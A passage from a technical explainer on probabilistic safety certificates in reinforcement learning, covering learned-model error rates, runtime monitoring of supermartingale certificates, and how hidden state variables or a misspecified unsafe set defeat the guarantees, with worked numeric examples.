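The guarantee holds only if the agent knows s and t exactly. Because their agent has to learn both, Huh and Yang measured how often it was wrong. On a simulated robot arm with a risk limit of 0.2, their best method wrongly classified an average of 4.1 percent of all states as safe, compared with 7.3 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method gives no confidence level, but unlike the linear program of Mazumdar and colleagues, it works with neural networks and continuous states.

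The newer sampling results assume known dynamics or cover a single step, so they don't replace either method. The shields with risk budgets also need known probabilities, although *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines shielding with learning the model.

### Watching a certificate after deployment

A system can also change after it is certified. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that tests whether Ph ≤ h still holds while the system runs. The monitor tracks the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that h will rise. The wealth grows when h rises by more than the certificate allows on average. As long as the certificate's condition holds, the wealth is a non-negative supermartingale. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. If the condition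 always holds, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent by Ville's inequality, however long the monitor runs.

Suppose the job in the running example restarts in state 2 after each run, and q has risen to 0.15 while the exit probability has fallen by the same amount. The true risk is now 0.25, above the certified 0.2. A step into state 3 raises h by 0.8, and an exit lowers it by 0.2. Even with the best fixed stake, the monitor needs roughly 680 visits to state 2 to reach a wealth of 20, and by then the system has failed about 100 times. If q had risen only to 0.11, the slack would cover the change and no alarm would be needed.

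Giacobbe and colleagues found that monitors often miss small violations, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a certificate still holds. When they weakened a standard linear controller by 5 percent, which violated the condition at every step, each of their three monitors raised an alarm in fewer than half of the 50 runs. At 20 percent, all three did so in every run. When violations occurred only in part of the state space, the monitor that gave more weight to past observations from nearby states did better. Over 18 settings of three control problems, it raised an alarm in 83.8 percent of runs, while the other two did so in less than 30 percent.

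### Errors that the inequalities cannot reveal

The Markov property is also an assumption, and it fails if the state leaves out something that matters. Suppose that half of all days are icy. A step from state 2 leads to state 3 with probability 0.2 on icy days and never on dry days, and the exit probability makes up the difference. If the state doesn't include the weather, the estimate from the records is the familiar 0.1, and h = (0.12, 0.2, 1) passes every test on the pooled data. The average risk from state 2 over all days is 1/6, which is within the bound of 0.2, but the risk on an icy day is 1/3, which exceeds it.

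Adding the missing information to the state fixes this. Huh and Yang add one bit that records whether the run has already been in an unsafe state. Their runs can continue after a failure, so without the bit the method would count every visit to U. For state 2 of the running example, it would give 1/3 instead of 1/6.

A monitor might detect the ice if the cold spell lasted long enough, because h would rise on average, but it would not detect an unsafe state that somebody forgot to include in U. Suppose state 2 is also harmful, say because the robot blocks a fire exit there. The transition probabilities may be exact, and the certificate still satisfies all four inequalities for U = {3}. The bound of 0.12 on the chance of reaching state 3 from state 1 is still correct, but the chance of harm from state 1 is 4/7.
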